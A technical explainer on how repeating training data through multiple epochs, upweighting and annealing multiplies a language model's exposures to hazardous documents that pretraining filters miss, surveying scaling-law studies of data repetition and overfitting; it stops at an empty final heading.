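# Repeated training data and the hazardous documents that filters miss

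## Why training data are repeated and what a filter misses

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a large language model goes through an enormous collection of text, the corpus, and learns to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers choose the text in the corpus, and some try to filter out documents that teach dangerous skills, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. Developers also decide how many times the model goes through each part of the corpus, and they often repeat good text.

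These decisions can work against each other. Suppose the filter misses a paper on a dangerous topic in virology, and the corpus holds two copies, the preprint and the journal's final version. The developer values scientific papers and gives them three times their natural weight, and training goes through the corpus twice. By the end, the model has trained twelve times on a paper that the developer meant to exclude.

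### Scarce text

Developers measure text in tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts, each usually a word or part of one. An epoch is one full pass over a set of training data. Unique tokens are the tokens in that data, each counted once no matter how often the run repeats it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) express the total number of training tokens as D = RU, where R is the number of epochs and U is the number of unique tokens. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that the developers of the Loopie models trained for four epochs on about 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion training tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that stopped after 0.89 of an epoch, before any document was repeated.

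Developers usually judge a training run by held-out loss, the model's prediction error on text outside its training data. This loss falls predictably as the model and its training text grow, so developers want more of both. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) begin *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by observing that computing power is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. A developer with spare computing power can therefore train on worse text or repeat the good text. A second pass over good text helps nearly as much as fresh text, though later passes help less.

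The best-known estimate of the supply is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research organization Epoch AI that was revised in 2024. The revised version estimates that Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open web datasets, contains 130 trillion tokens, the part of the web that search engines index contains 510 trillion, and the whole web, including closed platforms, contains 3,100 trillion. The figure for the indexed web is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

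Much of that text is junk. Based on other researchers' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues think a developer can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. They then adjust upward, by at most a factor of five, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. In a June 2024 summary of the work, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure counts the same text several times. They credit repetition with a factor of two to five, which implies roughly 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens.

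Training runs are now approaching that amount. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 and 33 trillion for DeepSeek's two newest models. (DeepSeek's figures count tokens trained on, so they may include repeats.) Under the 2024 forecast, developers would use up the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. A later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, keeps the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. It warns that the largest runs could exhaust it before 2030 if training sets keep growing 2.7 times a year, though it expects synthetic text and images to fill the gap. The three developers' figures show no such growth since Qwen3, but some of the largest developers publish no figures.

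The web still holds unused text, but good text runs short, and it does so much sooner for some languages and subjects. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a count in which Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and English nearly half.

### Upweighting and annealing

A developer who is short of good text can repeat some sources more than others. Upweighting means showing a source more often than its natural share of the corpus would give. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of upweighting for Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. For the main stage of pretraining, they list about 16.35 trillion raw tokens, much of it web text already sorted by quality when they received it. They planned two to six passes over most of the high-quality and synthetic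 text, 8.4 passes over a scarce pool of the best German web pages, and none over the medium-quality web pools, which held about 4.3 trillion tokens. The

 plan came to 23.05 trillion tokens including repeats, of which the run used about 20 trillion.

In that case, the developer leaves trillions of tokens unused and repeats better ones instead. The choice matters for hazardous documents because scientific papers are among the sources that developers value highly. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), which studies how to choose a data mixture, uses PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, as one of two high-quality sources beside a general web crawl. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose developers instead treat the number of duplicates of a document as an indirect sign of its quality. They give a web page a weight of 3 if it has two to five duplicates and a weight of 10 if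 it has more than a thousand. In sources outside the web crawl, including PubMed and other archives of papers, a document that appears more than once gets a weight of 2. Under a rule like this, wide circulation gives a hazardous paper more weight if the filter has missed it.

Many runs end with annealing (also called midtraining), a late stage of pretraining with a falling learning rate and a larger share of selected, high-quality data. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. In the Soofi S run, it fell a hundredfold over about 5 trillion tokens, and the team then trained on another 1.58 trillion at the low rate. They dropped the weaker web text and raised the share of code and German. Sources already repeated several times typically got one more pass. Droste and colleagues put their best text in this stage because they believe the model retains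 text best while the learning rate is falling. If they are right, a document seen during annealing has more influence than one seen equally often earlier, and a simple count of exposures understates that influence.

### Exposures and share

The number of exposures of a document is the number of times a model trains on it. For the virology paper it comes to

exposures = copies in the corpus × epochs × extra weight = 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

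When a developer sets a separate epoch count for each source, as the Soofi S team does, that count already includes the extra weight but not the passes during annealing. The number of copies is the hardest factor to determine. Even in the OPEN-1B run, which lasted less than one epoch, the same web page can appear in the corpus twice, because DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu both draw on Common Crawl and the team relied on the duplicate removal that each source's makers had done.

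The number of exposures to a document can change independently of the document's share, which is the fraction of all training tokens that come from it. Repeating the whole corpus, for example, increases the exposures but doesn't change the share. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, and scientific papers make up 50 billion of them, or 5 percent. If the developer trains for two epochs instead of one, the model sees each paper twice, but it also sees every other document twice, so papers are still 5 percent of the training tokens.

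Now let the developer train for one epoch and triple the weight of the papers. They supply 150 billion tokens out of 1,100 billion, or 13.6 percent. Each paper has three exposures and about 2.7 times its former share. In general, if a source makes up a fraction p of the corpus and gets a weight w, the share of each document in it grows by a factor of

w / (1 − p + wp),

which stays close to w as long as the source is small. Upweighting a source raises both the count and the share. In the virology example the two epochs contribute only to the count, and the triple weight contributes to both.

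Repeating a whole corpus leaves each document's share of the training data unchanged when compared with a single epoch over the same corpus, which is a shorter run. But a developer may instead be choosing between four epochs over one corpus and one epoch over a corpus four times as large, which take the same amount of computing power. In that comparison, repetition makes the share of each document it keeps four times as large. If the larger corpus is of the same kind and the filter works equally well on it, the larger corpus also contains about four times as many missed documents, each seen once. The total number of exposures to the dangerous topic is then about the same, but repetition concentrates them on fewer documents. It is unclear whether a model learns more about a subject from four passes over one paper or from one pass over each of four papers.

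### What a filter leaves behind

A pretraining filter has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it must use little compute on each one. It usually starts by searching for words that rarely occur outside the dangerous topic, because searching for fixed strings takes very little compute. Documents with enough of these words go to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples to score how likely a document is to be on the topic. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold set by the developer. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering for dangerous biology, sent documents to the classifier if they contained at least two listed words.

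Documents get through at both steps. A paper with only one listed word, perhaps because it uses an older name for an organism, never reaches the classifier. Another paper reaches the classifier but scores just under the threshold because it doesn't resemble the labeled examples. The table shows invented counts for a small corpus of a million documents, of which a thousand are on the dangerous topic.

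| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dangerous topic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| On other topics | 3,800 | 995,200 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,750 | 995,250 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 950 out of 4,750, or 20 percent. The 50 hazardous documents that stay in the corpus are the residual documents.

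Lowering the threshold catches more of the 50 but also discards more harmless text, especially ordinary biology and medicine, which resemble the target. That loss is serious for a developer who upweights science because good scientific text is scarce. In a real corpus, nobody can fill in the table, so developers estimate recall on a sample with known labels. If the sample lacks the unusual documents that the filter misses, the estimate will be too high.

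### Reciting a document and knowing what it says

A model can learn different things from a residual document. Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. The common test is to give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with the exact original text. Usable knowledge is the ability to answer questions about what a document says, in any wording. To test for it, EleutherAI's researchers had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the dangerous topic they were studying. They then put the questions to their own models without showing them the abstracts, so the models could answer correctly only by using knowledge stored in their parameters or by guessing.

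Misuse depends mainly on knowledge that a model can apply to a user's questions. Someone who wants help with a dangerous procedure will ask about it in their own words, and will want to know which step went wrong or what can replace a reagent they cannot buy. A model that can only continue a passage from its opening is of little use to them, since anyone who can supply the opening probably has the document. A model that can correctly explain a paper's method is more worrying, even if it cannot recite a single sentence of the paper. Some procedures do depend on an exact quantity or sequence, and for those, word-for-word recall is part of knowing how to carry them out.

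Much of the research on repetition does not measure what a model learns from the hazardous documents a filter misses. Chai and Xiong, for example, measure held-out loss and point out that studies of memorization are a separate line of work. Held-out loss is an average over a great deal of text, so it could stay flat while a model learned one missed paper thoroughly. It could also get worse without the model having learned anything dangerous.

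If the model trains twelve times on each of the 50 residual documents in the table, it has 600 exposures to them. Without the filter there would have been 12,000 exposures, so the filter prevents 95 percent of them, and that percentage stays the same however often the developer repeats the data. The model's knowledge may not fall by the same proportion. If one exposure teaches almost nothing and twelve teach most of what a paper contains, repetition could make a harmless set of missed documents dangerous. But repetition can't make up for the 950 papers the filter removed if the remaining 50 cover too little of the subject. The question is how much usable knowledge a model gains from training on the missed documents many times, and how close that brings it to a model trained on unfiltered data. No published experiment appears to vary both the number of epochs and the filter's miss rate, so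 the evidence has to come from experiments that vary one of them at a time.

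## Repeating a whole corpus: the scaling studies of 2023 and 2026

Several research groups have each trained hundreds of models to find out how many epochs over a corpus are worth the computing power. A developer who follows their advice also determines how many times the model trains on each hazardous document that the filters missed.

### The Chinchilla formula

Most of this work starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 together with a language model called Chinchilla:

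L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the held-out loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because no model can always predict the next word of a text. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training text, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many small runs, then use it to forecast the loss of a large one. For C4, a filtered web corpus, one fit gives about 0.35 for both α and β, so doubling the text cuts B / D^β by about 22 percent.

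Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model gets fewer tokens. The loss formula shows which combination gives the lowest loss, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, but it assumes that every token is new.

### Four epochs in 2023

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what happens when the tokens are not new. They trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. Each run repeated its entire dataset and reshuffled it after every epoch. (Repeating only a small part of a corpus many times can do much more damage.)

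One group of runs fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. For a model half that size, scores on 19 language tasks showed no significant difference up to about four epochs, then started to drop.

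To fit repetition into the Chinchilla formula, they replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data D′. This is the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much as the repeated ones. They assumed that each pass over the corpus is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it, which leads to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) / R*))

where U and R are again the unique tokens and the epochs, and R* is a constant that controls how quickly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 runs gave R* ≈ 15.4.

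For four epochs, the exponential is e^(−3/15.4) = 0.823, so D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177) = 3.73U. The three repeated passes are together worth 2.73 passes over new text, or 91 percent as much as three new passes. For 16 epochs, D′ is 10.6U. The 15 repeated passes are worth 64 percent as much as new text on average, and the last is worth only 39 percent as much. D′ never exceeds 16.4U, however long the run continues.

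D′ grows with every epoch, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off. But a model that trains too long on the same text overfits, which means it fits details peculiar to that text and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own experiments, for instance in models trained for 44 epochs. They acknowledged that their formula doesn't allow for overfitting, and they left out the affected runs they could identify when they fitted the constants. They expected suitable training settings to prevent the damage.

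Chai and Xiong show that no choice of constants can fix the formula. If a repeated token is worth at least nothing and at most as much as a fresh one, then a model that trains for several epochs can't end up worse than one that trains on the same text once. But the model did end up worse in 21 of the 80 repeated runs for which they could check this.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues took a different approach. They count every repeated token as fully useful but charge separately for the overfitting it causes. The simplest version of their formula is

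L = E + A / N^α + B / (RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

The final penalty term grows with each extra epoch and is larger for a big model trained on a small corpus. The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits.

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, another filtered web corpus. The repeated runs covered a smaller range, up to 500 million parameters, 800 million unique tokens and 16 epochs. Across the 81 repeated runs in the main study, the effective-data formula accounts for 58 percent of the variation in loss, and the simple penalty accounts for 95 percent. A version of the penalty with four constants instead of one accounts for 99 percent. This version grows with (R − 1)^1.675, so doubling the number of extra epochs roughly triples the penalty.

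The table uses the published constants to show how the gain and the penalty trade off for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. It leaves out the terms for the floor and the model's size, which don't change with the number of epochs. The last column gives the data term under the effective-data formula, fitted to the same runs. All values are in nats, a unit of prediction error.

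| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum | Effective-data formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The two formulas nearly agree up to four epochs, which is why the 2023 advice held up for short runs. At 16 epochs, the loss is higher than at four under the formula with the penalty, but still falling under the effective-data formula.

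Lovelace and colleagues also tested each formula by using it to plan new training runs, since a formula can fit old runs well and still lead to bad choices. In one test they allowed 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, used each formula to choose a model size and a number of epochs, and trained all three models. They compared the models by perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeats as new text, led to 700 million parameters, ten epochs and a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data formula led to 950 million parameters, seven epochs and a perplexity of 19.3, and the penalty formula led to 2.2 billion parameters, three epochs and a perplexity of 17.7. The penalty formula also gave the best results in the two other tests, which used less computing power.

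This contradicts the 2023 paper, which recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues reanalyzed the 2023 runs and traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to another team's results. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the 2023 paper's own single-epoch runs, that paper's formula also favored larger models and fewer epochs. Following this advice, a developer whose computing budget grows while the corpus stays the same should eventually reduce the number of epochs, and the model would then train fewer times on each document the filters missed.

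### Weight decay

That conclusion depends on how the developer trains, and especially on weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, write the update as

θ ← θ − η × (∇L + λθ)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest. The strength of the decay is λ. With λ at zero, the update is ordinary training. With a larger λ, a parameter keeps a large value only if the training text keeps pushing it there, which makes it harder for the model to fit every quirk of the text.

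The usual strength is 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to 1.0, the overfitting constant P fell by roughly 70 percent, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. At 3.0, P fell to 0.0008. Switching to FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version of the corpus, changed P by only 5 percent.

However, strong weight decay gave a higher loss in single-epoch runs at every level of computing power, so it helps only when text is scarce enough. For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues estimated that it becomes the better choice above about 3 × 10^18 operations. With three times that much computing power, the best option under standard weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 23.1. Under strong weight decay, it was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached 20.3. A developer who adopts the better setting therefore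 also has reason to train on each document three times as often.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, had already found that repeated data calls for much stronger weight decay. They asked how good a model one could train on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise. When they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, up to the largest size they tried, 1.4 billion parameters. The best weight decay for their largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the best runs took 8 or 16 epochs.

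They did even better with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several independently trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that such averaging also reduces the damage late in a run and moves the best stopping point to a later epoch.

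These findings weaken the case for any fixed limit on the number of epochs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes Lovelace and colleagues for holding training settings fixed as the model grows, which leaves their recommended runs short of what the same text allows.

### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong used the same models to measure whether another epoch is better than stopping and how much better fresh text would be. The first comparison matters to a developer who has run out of text, and the second to one who has more available. Their main runs cover 23 million to 361 million parameters, 1 to 16 epochs, and 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter.

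For each repeated run, they looked up how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss in one epoch. If that number is F, then

value of a repeated token = (F − U) / (D − U)

where D is again the total number of training tokens. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they are worthless. For example, they trained a model with 59 million parameters for two epochs on 25 billion tokens, and its loss matched that of about 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The value is therefore (46.2 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.85. This estimate is shaky, because the loss hardly changes with more data at that point. A measurement error of 0.002 bits per byte, the smallest difference they treat as real, could move the value anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

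Across the main runs, each token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Later epochs lost value at very different rates across runs. After eight epochs, a repeated token was still worth about 0.65 fresh tokens on average in runs with 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less in runs with 5.

For the comparison with fresh text, Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depends almost entirely on one variable:

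z = (R − 1) × N / U

Here z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same combination that appears in the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The extra loss compared with fresh text is about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte. A run with four epochs and 20 training tokens per parameter has 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 = 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. This increase is small, consistent with the 2023 finding.

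The critical epoch count is the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. Chai and Xiong's fit is

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

The formula gives 2.7 × 2.05 = 5.5 epochs for 20 training tokens per parameter, repeats included, and 2.7 × 3.93 = 10.6 for 300. The measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 for runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10.0 to 11.8 for runs with 300, so the formula is slightly too high at the lower end. Model size makes hardly any difference when the number of tokens per parameter is the same.

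Four epochs is therefore a cautious limit for a model that trains on a lot of text for its size, as many current models do. Kim and colleagues describe runs with 2,000 tokens per parameter. The formula would put the critical count at that ratio at about 17 epochs, but that is far outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested. They also used no weight decay, and with it the critical counts would probably be higher.

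Studies disagree about the trend itself. Qin and colleagues, also in 2026, concluded that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong point out that Qin and colleagues calculated token values by working backward from a fitted formula, which turns a tiny error in the loss into a large error in the value of a token. Reading the values off measured losses seems safer, but the two studies also used different weight decay, so the difference in method may not explain all of the disagreement.

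The order of the repeats also matters. In most of these experiments, the model goes through the whole corpus before it sees any document again. When Chai and Xiong instead repeated each chunk several times in a row, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same text and number of epochs. The kind of text made a difference too. After 16 epochs on code, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it hadn't risen at all. Chai and Xiong attribute this to code being more predictable than prose.

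### Why larger models seem more or less tolerant

Some studies find that repetition harms larger models more, while others find that size makes little difference or even helps. The variable z explains most of this disagreement, because the studies hold different things fixed when they make the model larger.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 million parameters for four epochs on 1 billion unique tokens. Then z is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and repetition raises the loss by about 0.006 bits per byte. If the developer makes the model ten times larger and keeps the same corpus, z rises to 3 and the loss increase to 0.066. The larger model looks much less tolerant of repetition, but if the corpus also grows tenfold, z returns to 0.3 and the difference disappears.

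Chai and Xiong's experiments support this. When every model had 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters reached it after about 4. When each model instead had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

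They also fixed the total number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and drew half of them from text that the model saw eight times. In this setup, repetition harmed larger models slightly less, raising the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and 0.022 at 1.2 billion. This is partly because small models use a large share of their parameters to store the vocabulary. Those parameters count toward z, but Chai and Xiong left them out when they set the 20 tokens per parameter.

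Large developers usually enlarge the corpus along with the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained for four epochs on a trillion unique tokens, z is 0.03. The predicted increase in loss is 0.0005 bits per byte, too small for Chai and Xiong to have detected in their own runs. This is an extrapolation, because their largest model had 2 billion parameters. If it holds, a developer training a model of that size can expose it four times to every hazardous document the filters missed, with almost no increase in held-out loss.

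### Diffusion language models

All the results so far come from autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. When a masked diffusion language model trains, an algorithm hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Different tokens are hidden each time, so a second pass over a document gives the model a somewhat different task from the first.

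Diffusion models benefit from many more epochs than autoregressive models. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. When they fitted the effective-data formula, the constant R* was about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for autoregressive models. For diffusion models, repeated text stayed almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500.

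Diffusion models also overfit eventually, although shorter experiments did not show it. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, analyzed more than 20,000 runs and found that the loss eventually rises, and sooner for larger models. Their fitted formula puts the best number of epochs at about 1,100 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion unique tokens, though they warn that the formula tends to overestimate this number.

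The advantage of diffusion models seems to come mainly from the random blanks. Gao and colleagues trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and compared their average accuracy on six benchmarks. An ordinary autoregressive model scored 46.8 percent and a diffusion model 48.1. Blanking out random input tokens while keeping the autoregressive objective gave 48.0, nearly the whole gain. Autoregressive models did even better with other ways of preventing overfitting, scoring 50.0 with a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also added random blanks to autoregressive training and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

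A developer therefore doesn't need a diffusion model to benefit from many epochs. As these methods spread, it could make sense to repeat a scarce, high-quality source dozens of times instead of a handful. The methods might also make a model retain less from each exposure, since they work by making the exact text harder to fit. None of these studies tested that on individual documents.

### Average loss and single documents

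All of these formulas predict held-out loss, an average that barely reflects any one document. Lovelace and colleagues measured it on 1,000 documents, each cut to 512 tokens. In the earlier example, 50 hazardous documents remain among 995,250. A random sample of 1,000 from that corpus would contain 0.05 of them on average, so about 95 percent of such samples would contain none. Even if a sample included one, the model would not have trained on that document, because researchers keep training and test data separate. Chai and Xiong, for example, removed every stretch of training text that exactly matched a stretch of the test set.

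The model's loss on its training text keeps falling even after its loss on new text starts to rise. Chai and Xiong found that the gap between the two losses widens with more epochs. The gap is an average over all kinds of text, so it could widen because the model learns to reproduce a few passages perfectly or because it fits every passage a little better.

The value of a repeated token is also a poor guide to what a model learns from a rare document. Researchers measure that value against fresh text that could teach the model the same general patterns of language. If a laboratory procedure appears in only one document, fresh text on other subjects cannot replace another pass over that document. A repeated token worth half a fresh one for reducing average loss could be worth much more for learning that procedure, or nothing if the model had already learned it. To find out, researchers have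 to control how often a model sees a particular document and then test the model on that document.

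## Repeating a small part of a corpus many times

A developer who gives scientific papers extra weight repeats the papers, while most of the other text is new to the model. The formulas for repeating a whole corpus don't describe this case. The new text between repeats limits overfitting, so the model can train on the papers more times before overfitting becomes a problem. But it may also memorize the papers and get worse at everything else.

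Researchers study this by mixing new text with a repeated pool, a small set of documents that the model trains on many times. If the run has T training tokens and a share f of them comes from the pool, then

f × T = R × (tokens in the pool)

where R is now the number of passes over the pool. With f fixed at 10 percent, the pool can hold 1 percent of T and repeat 10 times, or hold 0.01 percent and repeat 1,000 times. Both runs take the same amount of computing power.

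### The Anthropic experiments of 2022

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In one large group of runs, 90 percent of the tokens were new and 10 percent came from a pool drawn at random from the same corpus. They varied the size of the pool, and smaller pools were repeated more often, the smallest more than 12,000 times.

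Repeating a small part of the data a few times or a very large number of times did little harm, and the damage peaked in between. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating about 0.1 percent of the data 100 times, which raised its held-out loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing the pool uses up much of the model's capacity, and they give a rough calculation to show why training would favor this. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorized has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth and predicts the rest only as well as the smaller model would, its average training loss is

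0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average, so it can push the model into this trade even though the model gets worse on new text. When the pool is large and repeats only a few times, the model can't memorize it. When the pool is tiny, memorizing it takes little capacity. In support of this reading, the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

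Repetition hurt the models' ability to copy more than their performance on ordinary text. Copying was measured by the loss on a text that repeats one Harry Potter paragraph 11 times, which a model can predict by looking back at the earlier copies. With only 3 percent of training tokens from the repeated pool, at the worst number of repeats, several models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary held-out text, the same share of repeats reduced effective size by at most about 15 percent. Repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it.

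Some of these models were trained further on Python code and soon lost most of their advantage on the repeated text. This suggests that later training can weaken what a model memorized from repeated text, though a higher loss on a text doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the facts in it.

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. The experiments predate the Chinchilla results, which changed how developers match the amount of training data to model size.

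### Where the damage peaks in newer models

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with training length matched to model size. They trained six model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The standard run had 20 tokens per parameter, and most of the smaller models also had runs with 5 to 80. Again, 10 percent of the tokens came from a randomly drawn pool of documents, each of which appeared up to 20,000 times, scattered among the new documents.

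Every model size had its highest loss at a middle number of repeats. Across the different sizes and training lengths, the worst run was 1.0 to 4.2 percent above the matching run without repeats, with a median of 3.1 percent. For the smallest model, the peak came at about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens. For the largest, it came at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. The length of training hardly moved the peak, and their fit depends only on the number of parameters N:

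most harmful number of repeats = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^−0.96

Doubling the model's size therefore almost halves the number. For a model with 800 million parameters, the formula gives 66, reasonably close to the figure of about 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found with a different corpus and much longer training.

Extending the formula to the sizes of models that developers release gives about 7 repeats at 8 billion parameters, close to the number of passes that some developers already make over scarce sources. Above roughly 60 billion parameters it gives less than one repeat, which is impossible, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it as an exact prediction for very large models. Counting the parameters that only store the vocabulary also distorts the trend. They make up about 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters. Without them, the six models span a factor of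 34 in size instead of 10, and the peak falls more slowly as models grow. Extending a line through the smallest and largest models then gives about 14 repeats at 8 billion parameters.

### Compute-equivalent loss

An increase of 3 percent in held-out loss sounds small, but removing it by training longer can be expensive. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore convert it into wasted computing power. They first fit a curve to the six standard runs without repeats:

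L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^−0.317

L is again the held-out loss, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For a run with repeats, the curve gives C*, the number of operations that would have reached the same loss without repeats. The compute-equivalent loss is 1 − C*/C, the fraction of its operations that the run in effect wasted.

The largest model was trained with about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats for that amount. With 67 percent as many operations, the curve gives a loss about 0.08 nats higher. That gap is less than 3 percent of the loss, yet it corresponds to a third of the computing power. At the worst number of repeats, the compute-equivalent loss (the fraction of computing power effectively lost) was 0.19 for the two smallest models and rose to 0.33 for the largest.

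Training on the repeated pool used only a tenth of the computing power. If the model had learned nothing from that text, the compute-equivalent loss would have been about 0.10. The other 0.23 comes from the repeated text harming what the model learned from the new text.

These figures are uncertain because each combination of settings was run only once and a curve with three constants was fitted to only six points. The weight decay was 0.01, a tenth of the usual strength. Lovelace and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay greatly reduces overfitting when the whole corpus repeats, so a developer who tunes weight decay for repeated data may lose much less than a third.

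### The same peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found a peak in linear regression, a much simpler learner that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In their version, the answer depends partly on inputs that the learner isn't given. Suppose it predicts house prices from floor area and a few other features, but not neighborhood. Some large houses in the data will happen to be in expensive neighborhoods, so the learner will attribute part of the neighborhood's effect on price to floor area.

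Such coincidences mostly cancel out across many different houses, but they add up across 100 copies of one house because every copy contains the same coincidence.

Suppose the total number of copied examples is fixed, as in the language model experiments. If the pool is large and has few copies of each house, most coincidences still cancel. If the pool is a single house with thousands of copies, the learner has to fit that house, but this determines only one combination of its weights, and the rest of the data determines the others. The damage is worst in between, where each house has enough copies to dominate and there are enough different houses to distort many of the weights. A learner with more inputs has more weights to distort, so the damage peaks at a larger pool, as it does for larger language models.

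The formulas for this learner agree with direct simulations. The result makes it less likely that the peak is specific to one network design or training method, but linear regression is too simple to predict how much performance a language model will lose.

### Duplicates in meaning

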